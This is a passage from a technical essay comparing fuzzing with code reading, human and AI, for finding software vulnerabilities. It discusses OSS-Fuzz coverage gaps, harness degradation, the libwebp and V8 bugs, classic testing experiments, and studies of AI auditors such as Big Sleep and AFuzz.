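Two days is short compared with the years OSS-Fuzz spends fuzzing a project. But ordinary fuzzers lack Magma's built-in checks, so they would not detect some of the bugs they trigger.

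### Code that nobody fuzzes

Real projects also contain many bugs like those that fuzzers never reached in Magma. GStreamer is the GNOME desktop's multimedia framework, and Ubuntu uses it whenever someone opens a video or a folder containing one. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024.

GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code. OpenSSL had 139, and harnesses for the compression library bzip2 covered 93% of its code. Seven years of fuzzing provided no evidence about bugs in the GStreamer code that the fuzzer never ran, and GitHub doesn't report how many of the 29 bugs were there.

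GitHub blames missed bugs on a false sense of confidence. Many developers aren't security experts, and they may assume that Google is protecting their project once OSS-Fuzz has accepted it. Some enrolled projects don't compile on the service, so they aren't fuzzed. Many important projects never enrol. Hassler and colleagues looked at 57 of the 100 most critical open-source projects and found that 28 used no fuzzing.

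The PDF library Poppler looks much better than GStreamer, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But Poppler relies on other libraries for much of its work, such as FreeType for fonts and libpng for images. GitHub concludes from their low coverage figures that OSS-Fuzz compiles these libraries without the instructions that record coverage. If a mutated PDF file makes FreeType run code it has never run before, the fuzzer doesn't detect this and discards the file.

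Evince and Papers, two document viewers that use Poppler, can also open DjVu files, a format for scanned documents that was popular around 2000. They do this with a library called DjVuLibre, which OSS-Fuzz's build left out although millions of computers had it installed by default. GitHub's researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague showed that opening one malicious file was enough to compromise a computer. Nobody could have learned of this gap from Poppler's coverage figures, because they didn't include DjVuLibre.

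Exiv2 reads and writes the information that cameras store in image files, such as the date and exposure. It joined OSS-Fuzz in 2021, and fuzzing then found several vulnerabilities, but researchers were still reporting new ones in 2025. GitHub attributes this to testers concentrating on the code that reads files, since attackers can obviously supply a malicious file, and neglecting the code that writes them. But websites that make thumbnails or convert images run the writing code automatically on whatever their users upload.

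GitHub recommends covering more than 90% of a project's code before trying more advanced techniques, and says this requires harnesses for the code that writes data too. But Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* that only about a third of the OSS-Fuzz projects they studied passed 50%, even though Google pays a reward for reaching that level.

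### Harnesses that stop working

Görz and colleagues mainly studied whether harnesses become less useful as the program around them changes. They followed 9,609 harness versions in 342 C and C++ projects between 2016 and 2024. A 2025 preprint covered 433 projects, but the published study includes only projects in which fuzzing had found at least one bug.

On average, the harnesses' coverage fell only slightly in the months after an update, and the number of bugs found per changed line of code stayed about the same. But about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and that share grew with time.

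The averages also exclude the worst cases, which are harnesses that no longer compiled. About 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds.

The researchers then examined 322 individual cases, most of them drops in coverage of at least five percentage points:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Very few saved inputs, or a sudden fall in their number | 158 |
| New or changed code in the project | 71 |
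| Code from other projects included in the total | 47 |
| Some of the project's harnesses no longer compiled | 27 |
| Other | 19 |

Some of these drops in coverage are harmless. For example, the coverage figure for one 255-line project fell by 93% when the report began to count 42,000 lines from two other libraries, but the fuzzer was still testing the project as thoroughly as before.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a more serious problem. At the end of 2022, OpenSSL stopped compiling in curl's fuzzing setup, which disabled some of the harnesses. The others still worked, so OSS-Fuzz did not report a failed build. Fuzzing was ineffective for about a year, until the developers fixed the problem in early 2024.

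The largest group in the table comes partly from a fault in OSS-Fuzz. When a coverage measurement ran out of memory or time, the service reported the partial result as if it were complete. For one harness of sudo, which lets Linux users run commands as an administrator, the reported number of saved inputs fell from about 12,000 to 21. Görz and colleagues have since worked with Google to fix the fault.

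A tiny collection of inputs can also be a sign that the fuzzer isn't making progress. If the packing line's scale scrambled its checksums and the harness left the check on, the dozen recorded messages would still cover most of the parser. The fuzzer could then run for years with high coverage and never test a new weight, because the messages it altered would fail the check.

Changing a program can also make a fuzzer's saved inputs useless. The developers of open62541, a communication library, changed its main loop to stop when it received a certain type of message. Many of the fuzzer's saved inputs triggered interesting behavior only after such a message, so they no longer tested that behavior.

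The clearest evidence that outdated harnesses miss bugs is that the number of bugs found per changed line rises in the first days after a harness is updated. Some of these bugs are new, because developers tend to change the program around the same time. But in the preprint, Görz and colleagues traced others to changes made before the update, so the old harness had run on code containing those bugs without finding them.

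The preprint also reports that fuzzing found one bug for every 14,474 changed lines in projects where harnesses covered less than 35% of the code, and one for every 3,985 in projects with higher coverage. If programmers in both groups make mistakes at the same rate, fuzzing with low coverage misses nearly three quarters of the bugs that fuzzing with higher coverage would have found. That is a big assumption, since projects that invest in fuzzing probably differ in other ways too. But better-tested projects might be expected to have fewer bugs, in which case the share missed would be larger.

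A bug can also block a fuzzer. If the program crashes on a large share of inputs, the fuzzer rarely reaches the code past the point of the crash. OSS-Fuzz's software checked 16,211 bugs for this, and Ding and Le Goues found that 11% were frequent enough to be classed as blockers. Görz and colleagues sometimes saw coverage rise without any change to the harness, because a developer had fixed such a bug.

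### A bug that good fuzzing could not find

Google's libwebp library decodes WebP images in Chrome, Safari and many other programs. In 2023, attackers were found exploiting a memory bug in it. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing libwebp with seven harnesses but had never reported the bug.

In *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, a post-mortem published by the security company SRLabs, the lead developer of AFL++ investigated whether any fuzzer could have found the bug. When the developer gave the existing harnesses an image known to trigger it, two of the seven crashed and AddressSanitizer reported the fault, so neither the harnesses nor the oracle explained why fuzzing had missed the bug. Input size limits didn't explain it either, because the image was only 236 bytes long.

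The bug was hard to trigger. Lossless WebP images use Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. The image file describes the codes, and the decoder builds five lookup tables from them. libwebp reserved memory for 2,954 table entries, a size its developers had calculated in advance. The malicious image's codes need 2,958 entries, so the decoder writes four entries past the end of the reserved memory.

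An image does this only if its tables fall within a very narrow range of sizes. If they are slightly smaller, they fit and nothing happens. If they are larger, the decoder rejects them as invalid. SRLabs estimates that a fuzzer would have to guess very specific values for about 20 bytes. Coverage would not help, because no new code runs as the tables approach the right size, and comparison tracing would find no value to copy into the file.

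Twenty bytes can take 2^160 values, or about 1.5 × 10^48. At 500 runs a second, trying them all would take about 10^38 years. More than one value may work, so this overstates the difficulty, but no plausible number of working values would make the search practical.

The developer tested this reasoning with a setup that strongly favoured the fuzzer:

- AFL++ recorded coverage only in functions that the program runs on the way to the bug, so that it would concentrate on them.
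- Many copies ran in parallel with different settings, including comparison tracing and two forms of context-sensitive coverage.
- One copy ran with AddressSanitizer.

AFL++ had not found the bug after three days. It found it only when the starting file already contained two thirds of the required tables, and that took about 40 hours.

The first version of the article announced that fuzzing could find the bug, but the fuzzer had succeeded mostly because a partly corrupted image was in its starting files by accident. Testers can easily make this mistake when they already have a file that triggers the bug, which is a reason to be careful with claims that a fuzzer "could have found" something. Google's test of the SQLite bug had the same pattern, since the researchers thought that AFL would succeed quickly only from a query very close to the crashing one.

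SRLabs thinks that symbolic execution wouldn't have helped either, and that probably only a formal proof of memory safety would have exposed the bug. Somebody did find it, though, because attackers were exploiting it before the developers knew about it.

SRLabs lists other famous bugs that fuzzers missed, and fuzzing failed at a different step for each. The harnesses were too limited to expose Heartbleed, an OpenSSL bug that could leak a server's private keys. Fuzzers don't check for bugs like Shellshock, which made the Bash command shell run commands hidden in its settings. As with the libwebp bug, fuzzers could not produce an input that triggered a memory error in how OpenSSL handled international domain names.

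The article also criticises OSS-Fuzz, although it doesn't blame the service for missing the libwebp bug. OSS-Fuzz runs each fuzzer for a few hours at a time, and preparation takes up much of that time if the program is slow or the collection of saved inputs is large. The service also uses libFuzzer to merge the results. LibFuzzer doesn't recognise some of the coverage that AFL++ records, and SRLabs estimates that each merge loses 10% to 20% of AFL++'s coverage. A bug that requires a long series of small steps is harder to find if the service keeps discarding some of them.

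### 140 million tests of one part of Linux

The tests on Magma and libwebp used ordinary programs that read a file. Fuzzing an operating system is harder because the fuzzer has to make a sensible series of requests to it. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, measured how well fuzzing works on eBPF, a feature that lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A verifier checks that each program is safe, a compiler translates it into machine code, and the runtime runs it.

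The researchers collected known eBPF vulnerabilities from kernel fixes, public vulnerability records and reports by syzbot, a service that fuzzes the kernel automatically. Kernel version 5.10 contained 514 of them. The researchers then ran Syzkaller, the best-known kernel fuzzer, on that version for 72 hours, and it ran about 140 million test programs.

| Part of eBPF | Code covered | Share of a sample of 642 known vulnerabilities | Types of crash found |
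|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 34% | 17.8% | 0 |
| Compiler | 27% | 8.4% | 0 |
| Runtime | 17% | 65.4% | 3 |

Overall coverage was 22%, and most of the growth came in the first ten hours. The three types of crash occurred about 290 times in total, all because one thread used a ring buffer, a block of memory for passing data along, while another thread closed it and freed the memory.

Syzkaller found only a race, even though races are hard for fuzzers to find. Its tests ran several operations at once, unlike a single-threaded harness, and this race was evidently easy to hit. Repeating the same operations millions of times is a good way to find a race with a wide window, but it doesn't help with the verifier, where finding a bug usually depends on what the loaded program does.

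Only 4,165 of Syzkaller's tests added coverage, and only 642 of those tried to load a program. The verifier accepted 368 of the 642. Two simple types of program, both for filtering network data, made up 91% of the attempts.

The verifier applies different rules to different types of program, but the coverage report counts a line as covered once one type has used it, even if the bug affects another type. Syzkaller covered 47% of the verifier's main file, but none of that code ran for more than three of the 11 program types that passed verification, and 57% of the covered code ran for at most two.

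Verifier bugs also pose an oracle problem, because wrongly accepting an unsafe program does not itself cause a crash. To expose the bug, the fuzzer would have to generate a program that goes on to do damage. Chen, Ming and colleagues compared the designs of three eBPF fuzzers and found that only Buzzer had its own oracle for verifier bugs, which recognises a single kind of mistake.

The comparison of one bug with 514 somewhat understates what fuzzing can find. The experiment lasted three days, whereas syzbot fuzzes the kernel year-round, and some of the 514 vulnerabilities come from syzbot's own reports. A longer run would have found more, but it might have needed to be much longer, because coverage had almost stopped growing after ten hours.

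### The price of one more bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how long fuzzers take to find bugs. They ran AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. Their results depend on whether a fuzzer is looking for the same bugs again or for new ones.

With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, so 100 machines could find in about 15 minutes what one machine finds in a day. But according to Böhme and Falk, each additional bug found within 24 hours might require twice as many machines. At that rate, ten more bugs would require about 1,000 times as many machines, and 20 more would require about a million times as many.

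Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few cards are easy to get and each new one is harder. The doubling can arise, for example, if a program has one bug that a fuzzer triggers once in 1,000 runs, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. The fuzzer will probably need about 1,000 runs to find the first bug, 2,000 for the second and 4,000 for the third. Real bugs aren't spaced so neatly, but if there are always some that are much rarer than the ones already found, the number of runs needed to find each new bug keeps multiplying.

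The model also explains why running several fuzzers in Magma finds few more bugs than running one. If every fuzzer finds the easy bugs first, a second fuzzer mostly finds the same ones.

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%, and by the 26th the share was below 5%. It then levelled off at about 2% and barely declined over the next 2,000 sessions. This seems at first to contradict the claim that each new bug takes twice as much fuzzing as the last. If that were so, the share should have kept falling.

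This is probably because the programs kept changing. Böhme and Falk's rule applies to a program that stays the same, but OSS-Fuzz tests the latest version every day. Görz and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and Böhme in which about 77% of the new bugs came from recent code changes. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage had changed in 79.5% of the sessions that found a bug and in 39% of the others. In about a third of the bug-finding sessions where coverage had changed, it had gone down, probably because developers had added a lot of new code.

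Years of continuous fuzzing are therefore good evidence about recent changes but weaker evidence about old code. A fuzzer that finds a bug every few weeks may mostly be catching new mistakes, while the old bugs that survived its first few weeks remain. FFmpeg's slice bug would fit this pattern.

### Bugs that are missing from the data

All these figures come from bugs that somebody found. OSS-Fuzz's records contain only bugs that its fuzzers triggered and its sanitizers or other checks detected. These records are useful for studying what fuzzers catch, but they can't show what share of bugs fuzzers miss.

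*Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of how long bugs survive. Ding and Le Goues found a median of five days between a bug's introduction and its detection, while a study of about 44,000 OSS-Fuzz reports found a median lifespan of 324 days. Both figures are too low as estimates for all bugs that a fuzzer could be looking for, because a bug that no fuzzer ever finds has no detection date and neither study can include it. FFmpeg's slice bug, which went undetected for 16 years, would not appear in OSS-Fuzz's records.

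The records are also incomplete for the crashes that fuzzers do trigger. OSS-Fuzz usually ignores a crash it can't reproduce unless the crash happens very often, so many crashes that depend on the timing of threads would go unrecorded. Ding and Le Goues found that, even with this filter, at least 13% of the reported bugs were hard to reproduce. Developers had left 86% of those unfixed, compared with 12% of the rest.

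Researchers then select projects in ways that exclude some of the worst fuzzing setups. In a 2026 study, Shirai and colleagues kept only projects with at least ten bugs, which left 563 of 1,311. They reasoned that a project with almost no bugs after a long period of fuzzing probably had a faulty setup or harnesses that tested very little. That makes sense for comparing programming languages, but it excludes the projects where fuzzing misses the most. Görz and colleagues required at least one bug, which has the same effect. Their preprint mentions 28 projects whose harnesses seemed not to work properly, and some of the developers may not have known.

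Magma avoids part of this problem because its makers didn't choose bugs according to how people had found them. But they could choose only among reported bugs, and they gave priority to recent and critical ones. This could bias the fuzzers' score of 43 out of 112, or 38%, in either direction:

- Fuzzers presumably found some of these bugs in the first place, and a bug that one fuzzer has found is easier than average for others.
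- The bugs in Magma have entries in the public vulnerability database, but Ding and Le Goues found that people rarely request such entries for bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds. Many bugs that are easy for a fuzzer may therefore never have been candidates for the benchmark.

Hassler and colleagues accept that such biases are unavoidable, because nobody knows how undiscovered bugs are distributed.

The 38% also applies only to the kinds of bug in the benchmark. Most of Magma's bugs are reads or writes outside the bounds of a piece of memory, the kind of bug sanitizers detect best. Memory bugs were a small minority in the samples from Mozilla, Apache and Linux, so fuzzers would probably score much lower on a benchmark with that mixture.

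## How does reading code find what running it misses?

Researchers have compared code reading with testing since the 1970s. Many later experiments build on the one reported in Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985).

### People reading small programs

Basili and Selby recruited 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals who wrote satellite software for NASA. They used four programs of 145 to 365 lines: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list functions and a database of references. The programs contained 34 faults, more than half of them made by the original programmers.

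Each participant examined three programs, using a different method for each:

- **Code reading.** The participant works out what each small block of code does, combines these into a description of the whole program, and compares that with the specification.
- **Functional testing.** The participant sees the specification but not the code, chooses inputs (including extreme values), and checks the output.
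- **Structural testing.** The participant sees the code, writes inputs that run every statement, and only then gets the specification to check the output.

The table shows the average number of faults that a participant found in a program:

| | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1982 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| Students, 1983 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |
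| Professionals, 1984 | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |

The differences in 1983 were not statistically significant. The professionals found the most faults by reading, even though they had mainly used functional testing in their work and the programs had no comments. They also found 3.3 faults an hour by reading and about 1.8 with either kind of testing.

The professional testers' inputs ran 97% of the statements on average, but running the code often didn't reveal its faults. Across the two groups for which Basili and Selby had the data, the testers' inputs made only 68% of the faults visible in the output, and the testers noticed 70% of those. The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. The code readers' estimates matched their results fairly well, but the functional testers' estimates had no relation to their results.

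### Which faults did readers find?

Basili and Selby sorted the faults by type. These are the three largest groups:

| Type of fault | Number | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Computation | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Control | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |

An interface fault occurs when a piece of code makes a wrong assumption about something outside itself. Two of the interface faults were sentinel collisions, like FFmpeg's slice bug. The database program used the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of its input, so it ignored any real record with that key and every record after it. The text formatter filled an empty buffer with the letter z and then ignored any line that began with a z. A tester working from the specification has no reason to try either value, but a reader can see the comparisons in the code.

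Functional testers did better on control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch. For example, the formatter printed a space before the first word of almost every text. Anyone who ran it could see that, while someone reading the code would have to follow its steps closely to notice.

Structural testers did worst on omissions, where the programmer left something out. They found 39% of the omissions, compared with 56% for readers and 61% for functional testers, and 44% of the structural testers found none in the program they tested. Trying to run every statement doesn't prompt a tester to look for a missing one, such as the permission check in `cancel_order`.

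### Where later experiments disagreed

*Efficiency of Software Testing Techniques* (Gómez, Cortés-Verdín and Pardo, 2017) lists 17 experiments of this kind. The only one that used professionals is also the only one in which readers found significantly more faults than both groups of testers. The other results conflict so much that Gómez and colleagues could not tell which method was most effective.

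*Functional Testing, Structural Testing, and Code Reading* (Juristo Juzgado and Vegas, 2003) examines which types of fault each method detects. *Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques* (Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues) summarises two such experiments by Juristo and Vegas. In the first, with 196 students, readers were less likely than testers to miss a fault hidden by another fault. In the second, with 46 students, readers did worse than testers on every type of fault.

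Juristo, Vegas and colleagues repeated the experiment eight times with 455 students in Spain and Uruguay (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, 2012). On average, 47% of the readers reported a given fault, while 79% of the students using functional testing exposed it, as did 78% of those using structural testing that covers every branch.

This gap is large, but the measurement favoured testing. Testers got credit for writing an input that exposed a fault even if they didn't notice the wrong output, while readers had to report the fault. If these testers had noticed 70% of the visible failures, as Basili and Selby's testers did, their score would have fallen from 79% to about 55%.

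The choice of faults also matters. Juristo and colleagues used no interface faults, the type on which Basili and Selby's code readers had the clearest lead. They also chose only faults that all three methods could in principle detect every time, which would have excluded a bug that had survived years of testing.

Even within this set, a fault's type didn't predict who would find it. Readers did better on one program than on another very similar one, and two faults of the same type could give opposite results in different programs. Juristo and colleagues concluded that the classification was not useful. The types in Basili and Selby's table are therefore weak evidence about which bugs reading finds. It may matter more whether ordinary inputs trigger the fault and whether the conflict is visible in the code.

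The experimental results agree more on the benefit of combining code reading with testing. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (1997), another replication, found that the methods were consistently much more effective when combined.

### Comparing two places in the code

Participants in these experiments could read a whole program in a few hours. A browser is too large for that, so auditors of large programs look for particular signs of bugs. One sign is two parts of the code that rely on incompatible assumptions, such as FFmpeg's 32-bit slice counter and its 16-bit table.

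Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, describe a similar bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Turboshaft, one of V8's compilers, represents a program as a network of operations and records how many inputs each operation has. Three parts of the code are involved:

- The field that stores the number of inputs has 16 bits, so it can hold at most 65,535.
- The code that creates an operation accepts a much larger number and discards the bits that don't fit.
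- V8 also runs WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs, and lets a WebAssembly program contain jump tables with up to 65,520 entries. Each entry can add one input to the operation at its destination.

A single table stays just under the limit, but two tables can lead to the same place. If each has 33,000 entries, the operation has 66,000 inputs. The field stores 464, and later stages of the compiler use the wrong number.

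V8's developers had written an assertion against this, but the version that users run leaves it out. A fuzzer testing a version with the assertion could have caught the bug if it had generated enough table entries. But as with FFmpeg's slices, coverage would probably not have guided the fuzzer to generate that many. Someone reading the code who suspects the 16-bit field can look for anything in V8 that might produce more than 65,535 inputs.

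### Knowing the algorithm

Some bugs arise because the code relies on a mistaken assumption about mathematics. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had found such a bug in CGIF, a library for GIF images.

GIF uses a compression method called LZW, which builds a dictionary of sequences that have already appeared and outputs a single code when one recurs. For the input ABABABAB, it outputs five codes, standing for A, B, AB, ABA and B, instead of eight letters. CGIF's code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original.

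That is nearly always true, but the model found a case where it isn't. If no sequence of pixels recurs, the compressor outputs one code per pixel and saves nothing. It also keeps adding sequences to the dictionary, which in a GIF has room for 4,096 entries. When the dictionary is full, the compressor outputs a "clear" code and starts a new dictionary. The clear code doesn't represent any pixel, so the output is longer than the input, and CGIF writes past the end of its buffer.

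A rough calculation shows why random images would be unlikely to trigger this. In an image with 256 colours, the dictionary fills after about 3,800 codes. By then, if the pixels are random, about 110 pairs of neighbouring colours will have recurred by chance. Each recurrence saves a code, and a full dictionary adds only one. So if CGIF reserved room for about one code per pixel, as the description suggests, a random image would not come close to overflowing it. To overflow it, an image needs thousands of pixels with hardly any repetition.

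Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could cover every line and branch of CGIF and still miss the bug. An ordinary large image also fills the dictionary, so the fuzzer has already run the lines that write the clear code. A reader who knows LZW can start from the worst case and work out an image that produces it.

### Looking for siblings of a past fix

Opus 4.6 first tried fuzzing Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, and then analysed its code, but found nothing significant either way. The model then read the project's commit history, the record of changes to the code.

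It soon found a change that fixed a security problem and worked out what the developers had corrected. It then searched for other places that called the same function, found one that lacked the correction, and wrote a file that made Ghostscript crash there.

A past bug fix can help a reader find other bugs because its code contains a requirement that may never have been stated before. The reader then only has to check whether the rest of the program meets that requirement. A fix also shows a mistake this project's programmers have made, and they may have made it again.

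The search can also start from a function that programmers often misuse. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, the model looked for calls to `strcat`, a C function that joins two pieces of text without checking that the result fits. It found several calls in a row that could overflow a buffer. Existing fuzzers had rarely run that code, because a run has to meet many conditions to reach it.

### Making the search for siblings systematic

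Park and Yun's system, AFuzz, applies the approach of the Ghostscript search to hundreds of past bugs. It starts from a bug report, as a fuzzer starts from a saved input. AI agents work out the cause of the old bug, suggest other places in the code that could have the same problem, and investigate each one. They then try to confirm each suspected bug by writing and running a program that triggers it.

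AFuzz also keeps a record, similar to a fuzzer's coverage table, that pairs places in the code with suspicions about them. It skips any pair that an agent has already investigated, so it doesn't waste effort on old bugs with much the same cause. It also picks old bugs whose causes are as varied as possible.

In about a month on V8, AFuzz went through roughly 750 of 3,146 past bugs and found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates, or about one new bug for every 20 past ones. It also found 19 bugs, including one duplicate, in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari, using the same past V8 bugs as starting points.

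A fuzzer or a pattern search would struggle to find the Turboshaft bug the way AFuzz did, by starting from a 2025 bug in Maglev, another of V8's compilers, which also stored a number of inputs in 16 bits. A JavaScript function with tens of thousands of variables triggered the Maglev bug. A fuzzer making small changes to that function would be unlikely to produce a WebAssembly program with two enormous jump tables, the kind of program that triggered the Turboshaft bug. The two compilers also store the number so differently that one search pattern would be unlikely to match both. Google's Big Sleep agent had found the Maglev bug, but the Turboshaft bug remained until AFuzz found it.

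In one of Park and Yun's comparisons, a single agent that divided up the work on its own did about as well as AFuzz, so the results don't show that AFuzz's four-stage design is important. Cost limited the experiment to less than a quarter of the past bugs. The method also needs a public record of old bugs to start from, and closed-source software usually lacks one.

### What an AI auditor does

Anthropic published the procedure it used with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the FFmpeg and OpenBSD bugs. According to Carlini and colleagues, it works like this:

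1. The model rates each file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. One that processes raw data from the internet or checks users' identities gets a 5.
2. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy focuses on a different file, so that they don't all report the same bug.
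3. Each copy gets the source code and a working version of the program on an isolated machine, with a short instruction that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
4. The model reads the code, forms a suspicion, and runs the program to test it. It may add extra output to the code or use a debugger, and it repeats this as often as necessary.
5. It reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with an input that demonstrates it.
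6. A separate copy of the model gets the report and decides whether the bug is "real and interesting". This removes bugs that are real but would affect hardly anyone.

People then check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the developers.

The packing line's parser might get a high rating because it reads raw messages. The model would then find the unchecked division on line 6 and work out that the divisor is zero at 350,000 milligrams. It would write a five-byte message with that weight, run the parser on it and confirm the crash. The second copy might check whether another part of the system already filters out empty trays.

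Running the program is less helpful for the fragile-item and crate-limit bugs, because neither causes a crash that would confirm the model's suspicion.

So an AI auditor of this kind both reads and runs code. It reads to find where to look and what input to try, which solves the problem of reaching and triggering a fault. The program's crash or a sanitizer's error report then serves as the oracle. AFuzz also runs code to check suspected bugs, as did the agent that wrote property-based tests for Python packages. In the Ghostscript search, the model tried a fuzzer before turning to the commit history.

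With this combination, a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes of computing if a test disproves it, so the model can follow weak suspicions. The search as a whole can still be expensive. The run that found the OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs it would be.

### Reading without running the program

In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Ugare and Chandra of Meta gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 two patches (proposed fixes) for the same bug and asked it whether the project's tests would give the same results for both. The agent could search and read all the code, including the tests, but could not run any of it. It could run only small, separate Python scripts to check how the language behaves.

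An ordinary prompt let the agent explain its reasoning in any form, while a structured prompt required it to fill in a template. In the template, it had to state what each patch changed, trace what each test would do under both patches, and give a specific counterexample if it predicted that the results would differ.

In one case, both patches were meant to print a year as two digits in Django, a framework for building websites:

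```python
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]      # patch 1
'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)         # patch 2
```

For the year 476, both lines seem to produce "76", and the agent with the ordinary prompt concluded that they were equivalent. The agent with the template looked up the definition of `format`. Python has a built-in function with that name, but this Django file defines its own, which expects a date and fails when it gets a number, so the first patch crashes. The bug comes from a wrong assumption about code somewhere else, like the interface faults that Basili and Selby's readers were good at finding.

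Ugare and Chandra tested the agent on 170 pairs of patches they had chosen for their difficulty. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | Ordinary prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Correct when the results were the same | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct when the results differed | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

The template cut the errors almost in half, but the agent took nearly three times as many steps. Most of the improvement came from pairs of patches with the same test results, where the agent stopped being misled by differences that didn't matter. Pairs with different results are more relevant to finding bugs, since one patch passes a test that the other fails. The agent still missed about one in six of these, usually because it didn't follow every relevant path or overlooked something that a test checked.

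On 200 randomly chosen patches from another AI agent, the structured prompt reached 93% accuracy, compared with 87% for the ordinary one. In the remaining errors, the agent had mostly assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed a library's behaviour from its function names, or noticed a real difference and wrongly dismissed it.

All these patches came from a public benchmark, so some of the bugs may have been in the model's training data. That could inflate the scores, though it should affect both prompts about equally. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

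The task is also easier than an audit, because the agent knows which few lines changed and can read the tests that decide the answer. Ugare and Chandra also tried a task closer to an audit, using 90 bugs from Java projects. They gave the agent a failing test without its error message and asked it to find the faulty lines. With the structured prompt, its first five guesses covered every faulty place for 47.8% of the bugs, compared with 43.3% with the ordinary prompt. The structured prompt did not help a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

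The agent missed some bugs in code that the test did not call directly. In one project, the test called a parser, but the bug was in a separate class that held the parser's settings, and the agent consistently overlooked it.

A thorough argument can also be wrong. When Ugare and Chandra had the agent answer questions about code, it once traced five functions and found an unusual input that seemed to cause trouble. It missed that code further along already handled that input, so it gave a confident but wrong answer.

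## What do AI readers and fuzzers find when both search the same code?

Basili and Selby could compare reading with testing because all their participants searched the same programs for the same faults. Several studies from 2026 compare language models and fuzzers in a similar way. In one study the two nearly tied, and in another the fuzzer found nothing. These results seem to conflict mostly because the researchers counted different kinds of bug.

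### Six months on Chrome's JavaScript engine

Google uses two automated systems to look for vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, generates JavaScript programs and runs them. Big Sleep is the AI agent that found the SQLite bug in 2024. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) counts what each system reported from April to September 2026. The count starts in April because Big Sleep began checking V8 automatically that month.

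The fuzzer Fuzzilli and the AI reader Big Sleep both look for bugs in newly added code. Many copies of Fuzzilli run continuously, and the first usually pick up a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day and is told to review the latest changes and write a test program for any bug it finds. Both report through ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Because Big Sleep has to demonstrate its bugs by running code, the two systems use much the same checks to tell whether a run has exposed a bug. The comparison therefore mainly measures how well they reach and trigger bugs.

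| | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

The method that found more bugs changes twice as the count gets stricter. The first row includes many V8 configuration problems that Big Sleep reported in its early months. In one case, the mechanism that should block unsafe settings didn't work properly yet. These were real faults, but they had little effect on security.

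The second row contains many duplicates. ClusterFuzz recognises a duplicate by its crash signature, which it derives from the functions that were running when the program crashed. One bug can crash a program in slightly different places, so it can have several signatures. Groß gives the example of a Fuzzilli report that ClusterFuzz filed on 11 May and closed later that day because the test program no longer crashed V8. No developer had touched the report, so somebody had most likely fixed the same bug in response to another one.

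Groß therefore counted a vulnerability report as actionable only if nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, and at least one code fix referred to it. This left 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and 47% of Big Sleep's. A fuzzer can hit one bug thousands of times by different routes, while an agent that has understood a bug needs to report it only once, so the difference doesn't show that Fuzzilli raises more false alarms.

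A lead of eight is weak evidence that one system is better, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large over 40% of the time if the two were equally good. The filter may also undercount Big Sleep's finds. When both systems find the same bug, the later report can be marked as a duplicate, and Fuzzilli usually starts on new code sooner. Groß gives no cost per bug because Google hasn't tuned either system for it.

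Fuzzilli is a much stronger baseline than AFL was in Google Project Zero's SQLite experiment, because specialists designed it for JavaScript engines like V8. Big Sleep roughly matched it on V8 code that was new to both tools.

### What does a 25% overlap mean?

Only about a quarter of the bugs that Big Sleep and Fuzzilli reported overlapped. If that is a share of all the distinct bugs, the two systems found about 66, of which both reported 16, only Big Sleep reported 29 and only Fuzzilli reported 21.

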